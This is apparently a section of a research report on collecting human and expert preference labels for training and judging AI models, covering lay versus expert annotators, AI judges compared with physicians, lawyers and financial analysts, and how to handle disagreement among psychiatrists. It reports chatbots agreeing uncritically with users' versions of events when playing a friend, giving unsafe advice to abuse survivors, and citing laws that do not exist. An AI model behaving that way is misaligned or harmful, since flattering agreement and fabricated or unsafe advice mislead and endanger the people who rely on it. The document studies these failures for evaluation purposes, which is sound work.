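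Once a preference is explicit, an AI can apply it well. Given a criterion and two answers, a reward model trained by Jia and colleagues picked the answer that fitted the criterion 97% of the time. This is easier than predicting a user's vote, because GPT-4o had written each criterion after seeing the answers. But the criterion can matter a lot, since the researchers' ranking of chatbots for users who like long answers was almost the reverse of their ranking for users who like short ones.

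People also prefer to be asked. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their own statements and judgments at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### How few comparisons may be enough?

For widely shared taste, a team can often train on choices people have already made, as LitBench does, and buy new comparisons mainly to check the result. About 100 pairs are enough for a first check. How many people should judge each pair depends on how divided they are. If 67% of people favour one text, a single annotator will pick the popular choice 67% of the time, a majority of 11 will pick it 88% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 96%. At the general chat rate of $3.75 per label, 11 judgments on each of 100 pairs would cost about $4,100. The pairs should include the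 kind of text the model will write, since judges that did well on human stories failed on AI-written ones.

When preferences may differ between groups, the number of people in the smallest group matters more than the total. With 100 people from a group, the estimated share who prefer one response has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a representative sample of 300, a group that makes up 10% of the population would have only 30 members, and the margin would be about 18 points. Researchers who need results for such a group should recruit more of its members than their share of the population, then weight the results if they also need an overall figure.

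Individual taste calls for human comparisons only if a product will adapt to each user. The developer would do well to start with a model trained on many people and ask the user about visible features, such as length, format or tone. A few well-chosen pairs can then capture preferences the user finds hard to put into words. If someone picks the shorter of two otherwise similar answers 65% of the time, it takes about 40 such choices to estimate that rate to within 15 percentage points, whereas unplanned feedback would require about 150 conversations. The developer should then check whether the personal version predicts the user's next choices better than the shared model does, and drop the personal data if it doesn't.

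## When does specialised work need expert annotators?

Specialised work needs expert annotators when a layperson can't see which answer is better and a machine can't check it. Being specialised is not enough:

| | A machine can check it | A machine can't check it |
|---|---|---|
| A layperson can see which answer is better | Whether a slogan has at most ten words | Which of two jokes is funnier |
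| Only an expert can see which answer is better | A formal proof, or a program with thorough tests | A contract clause, advice about chest pain, a reply to someone in despair |

Much of mathematics and coding now belongs in the lower left. Few people can follow an advanced proof, but a proof checker can confirm every step if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Developers can train a model on the checker's results without asking a mathematician which answer is better. Tests don't cover everything in code, though. For the code in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also asked their software engineers whether a program had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding style.

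Most professions include some work with checkable answers and some that calls for judgment. *ICBCBench* (2026) tests AI systems separately on financial questions with a definite answer and on research reports that require judgment. Grok-3 DeepSearch answered only 10% of the English questions correctly, yet its English reports scored 56 out of 100. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 27.5% and 63. So a polished report is weak evidence that its facts are right. A bank would do well to check whatever it can automatically and reserve its analysts' time for the rest.

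### What laypeople miss

Anyone can tell whether a reply sounds kind, so emotional support may not seem to need expert annotators. If a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she no longer cares, a reply can comfort the user, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend doesn't care. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of agreement endorsement and test whether laypeople notice it.

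In one experiment, GPT-5.6 answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more comforting. But as a friend, the model agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than as a therapist, and did less to suggest other interpretations.

Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults then rated some of the replies. The laypeople were told to look for endorsement, using a simplified version of the same criteria, but by majority vote they identified only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained annotators had marked. They also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, rating them 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a model on these people's preferences would probably do little to make it question a user's version of events.

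The trained annotators also struggled with endorsement, where their weighted kappa was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting. The average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well (0.41), although averages vary less than one person's ratings. Endorsement can be the right response when someone really has been treated badly, and Chi and colleagues didn't follow what happened to users. The study is good evidence that lay ratings of helpfulness miss a difference between replies, but not that the therapist's replies were better for people.

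Missing a flaw is more dangerous when the answer is about physical safety. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice for people whose partners use phones, accounts or trackers to monitor them. Experts found that 86% of 268 answers from four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Some answers recommended a VPN, which does not stop spyware already on the phone. Many failed to warn that losing access could provoke the abuser.

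The researchers then asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings didn't differ detectably between answers the experts considered flawless and the rest. The chatbot with the highest share of unsafe answers, 74%, had the highest average confidence rating, though its lead over GPT-4o and Claude was too small to be meaningful.

The study doesn't directly compare experts with survivors, because the survivors weren't asked about accuracy or safety, and only 22 of the answers were flawless. Survivors also knew things the experts didn't. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard when a spouse pays the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. The researchers had deliberately left questions of practicality to the survivors. A developer of such a chatbot needs both groups, each judging what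 it knows about.

In law, laypeople may not know which facts matter. For *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates, some of them law students, read about a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 87% of the key details and the others 68%. Someone who doesn't know a fact matters is unlikely to notice when an answer fails to ask about it. Fluent writing makes flaws even harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in a Polish professional exam, and some cited laws that don't exist. The researchers warn that such texts can seem legally correct to non-experts.

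Experts and laypeople sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and ordinary users both rated AI answers above answers written by therapists, although only 23 of the raters were therapists. Before paying for thousands of expert labels, a team can have both groups label the same hundred pairs. If experts agree with laypeople as often as they agree with one another, the cheaper lay labels are probably good enough.

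### Do AI judges match doctors?

An AI judge might detect what laypeople miss and cost much less than an expert. In Chi and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the trained annotators' average ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.63 to 0.72. On endorsement, their kappas were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for laypeople.

The broadest test comes from Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, who gathered 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers in seven earlier studies. In September 2026 they reported how often Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with those scores:

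| Task | Physicians with one another | Best of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning in *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing a patient's care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

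No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. The table shows only the best judge for each task, so it overstates how well any single judge would do across all five. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time. A hospital that chose Claude because it did well on emergency cases would have greatly overestimated its agreement with physicians on the landmark cases.

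A few expert scores can fix much of this. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller, 32-billion-parameter model on 2 to 46 scored cases per task, and it then matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three of the five tasks. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on the *NEJM* Healer cases it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

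The tuned model learns the standards of the physicians who supplied the scores, including any leniency. Buckley and colleagues see this as an advantage because a hospital could replace the generalists' scores with specialists' and get a judge that applies the specialists' standards, though someone must still decide which physicians' scores to use.

That choice can change whether an AI judge seems too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether chatbots noticed that something was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each rated between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious. One independent clinician accepted 52% and another 70%. All four judges were too lenient by the first clinician's standard, but at least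 one was stricter than the second. The sample was also flawed, because 14 of its 33 shortened prompts could still be answered.

Reviews of the medical literature find that agreement between AI judges and experts depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement rate of 83% across 13 studies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82–0.93 on easier, structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47–0.71 on harder tasks involving diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another at only 0.57–0.73 on the harder tasks, so errors by the AI judges do not explain most of the drop.

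Averages can also hide an AI judge's failure on a particular criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately.

Even with a reference answer, an AI judge doesn't match an expert. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a group of medical experts the official answer to each question and asked them whether a model's answer was correct. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.65, compared with 0.92 among the experts themselves after the researchers removed one person who disagreed with the rest. DeepSeek relied more on how closely the wording matched the official answer, while the experts noticed errors such as medical terms that don't exist.

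Older results are weak evidence about current models. In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared AI judges with experts in dietetics and mental health. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus matched expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine only 64–69% of the time on average. Those were multiple-choice labels rather than preferences.

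### Law and finance

Legal exams make AI judges look more reliable than they are on real cases. *LegalScope* (2026) found that automatic scores correlated at 0.91 with human scores on answers to public law exams, but at only 0.31 with the scores of two practising Chinese lawyers on real cases. The lawyers agreed moderately well with each other (weighted kappas of 0.56 to 0.68), so they shared a standard that the automatic scores didn't match. Many of the answers cited plausible rules in fluent prose but applied a rule too broadly, left out a condition, or added facts that weren't in the case.

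AI judges have done better on other legal tasks. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an AI judge's scores for AI-written appeal judgments correlated with those of four legal experts at 0.45 to 0.77. Questions about Korean statutes, which come with official answers, are easier still to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human evaluators on these questions 88% of the time. Even with an official answer for comparison, it sometimes accepted vague answers that failed to name the responsible ministry and marked down answers that were more detailed than the official one.

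An AI judge may also share the layperson's view of the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) asked eight models questions about contracts that earlier researchers had put to laypeople and legal professionals. It reports that most models' answers were closer to the laypeople's. Like the laypeople, the models judged hidden fees unfair but expected courts to enforce them. The models were playing ordinary people, so an AI judge instructed to think like a lawyer might do better.

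In finance, AI judges seem to agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. In *ICBCBench*, published in June 2026, AI judges agreed with experts on 72.9% of pairs of reports, and experts agreed with one another on 71.1%. But the judges followed detailed rubrics that experts had written and reviewed, so the experts' knowledge was already in the instructions. The comparison also covered only 15 questions, after the researchers had excluded the reports on which experts agreed least.

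*Fund2Persona* (June 2026) found 78.7% agreement between AI judges and people on personalised financial advice. Only five of the fifteen people worked in finance, so the result mostly reflects what investors like.

Expert grading is expensive, which gives researchers a strong incentive to use a model as the judge. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), each annotator took tens of hours to grade a single investment report. At $150 an hour, 20 hours would cost $3,000. The paper compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with eight experts and chose GPT-5, which agreed with the experts most often.

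A model judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with one another because agreement between experts is low. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing AI-written research reports, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs, but experts who agree so little can't provide a firm standard for any judge.

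### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

The most detailed study of such disagreement comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented user messages. The messages covered problems from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, some described openly and others hinted at. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies.

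The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, rating every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the intraclass correlation, for which researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor:

| Quality | One psychiatrist's ratings | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
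| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The three psychiatrists disagreed widely about replies in situations where mistakes could be fatal. Their ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for replies to suicidal users and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, but the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

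Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different clinical approaches. The first was generally satisfied if a reply couldn't hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and gave the lowest ratings overall.

Two of the psychiatrists judged boundaries by reasonable but very different standards. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the first rated 4, the third gave 163 a 2.

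The choice-blindness experiment showed that people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. But a pattern this regular is hard to attribute to carelessness, and it fits the rule the third psychiatrist described.

### Would comparisons have gone better?

The study used rating scales, so it doesn't show how often the psychiatrists would have chosen the same reply from a pair. If one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another, the intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts this as disagreement, even when both prefer the same reply. The third psychiatrist gave almost every reply the same score on boundaries, so those scores reveal very little about which reply that psychiatrist would have chosen.

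Experts can also be less reliable at comparing outputs than at rating them. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians rated conversations in which an AI explained to simulated patients what to do after leaving hospital. Nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, so the physicians agreed closely on the overall standard but couldn't reliably rank one conversation above another, as a preference label requires.

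Three psychiatrists trained in the United States are also too few to represent their profession. Each rated every reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

The harm ratings are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later say that higher harm scores mean more harm. The third psychiatrist gave average scores above 4.7 on both harm scales, which could mean that this person thought the replies were very dangerous or very safe. The argument that the third psychiatrist's ratings formed a coherent whole depends partly on the scores meaning "very dangerous". The evidence on boundaries doesn't have this problem.

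### What to do when experts disagree

The usual ways of merging labels can hide disagreement between experts. If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. When three experts compare pairs of responses, a majority vote lets any two who share an approach overrule the third every time. Discarding the most disputed pairs, as NVIDIA does, could remove many of the cases about suicide and psychosis that are most important for a safe model to handle well.

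Sometimes a developer can measure results instead of opinions. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk to people with dementia, a task for which clinicians have many methods and no agreed standard. One method gently corrects a patient's false belief, while another goes along with it. The researchers used a simulated patient and rewarded each message by the change it produced:

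reward = distress before the message − distress after it

Distress is scored from 0 to 3, so a message that lowers a crying patient's score from 3 to 1 earns 2 points. Six caregivers and four experts then preferred the trained model to others in comparisons. But a simulated patient may not react like a real one, and calming someone now isn't always good care. A separate AI judge therefore scored whole conversations and penalised agreeing uncritically with the patient, which again raises the question of whose standard to use.

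If expert opinion is all there is, a developer has three main options.

The experts or the company can first agree on a policy that sets out what a good reply must do, before anyone labels anything. This works well for rules that can be stated exactly. If a company decides that every reply about mental health must mention that it comes from an AI, a program can check most replies without a psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues object that long discussion can produce conformity rather than agreement, and that one expert may have to give up a defensible position. They are right that a policy doesn't settle who is correct, but a chatbot has to do something, and a written policy at least lets outsiders see which approach the company chose. A more serious limit is that no policy can specify in advance how direct to be with every person who hints at suicide.

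**Each expert's labels can be kept separate.** Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, and storing their labels under it. A crisis line could then give more weight to labels from clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be in crisis or just curious. It is also expensive, because each approach needs more than one psychiatrist to separate the approach from one person's habits. Three approaches with three psychiatrists each would require nine labels per pair, which would cost about $1,157 at the expert rate used earlier, instead of $386 for three.

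A reward model can be trained to predict how divided experts will be, rather than a single score. Jafari and colleagues recommend that the system be more careful or involve a person when predicted disagreement is high. However, a few labels per pair are a poor guide to the spread of opinion. If a profession is evenly split, three experts will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. If 90% of experts share one view, at least one of three will dissent on 27% of pairs. Predicting that experts will be divided also doesn't determine what the model should write. Caution carries its own risk, as Jafari and colleagues note, because a chatbot that is too quick to refer people elsewhere may cut off those who have no one else to turn to.

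A company can combine these options by setting a policy for the few rules that every reply must follow, keeping the individual labels for everything else, and using disagreement to decide which cases to show to more experts.
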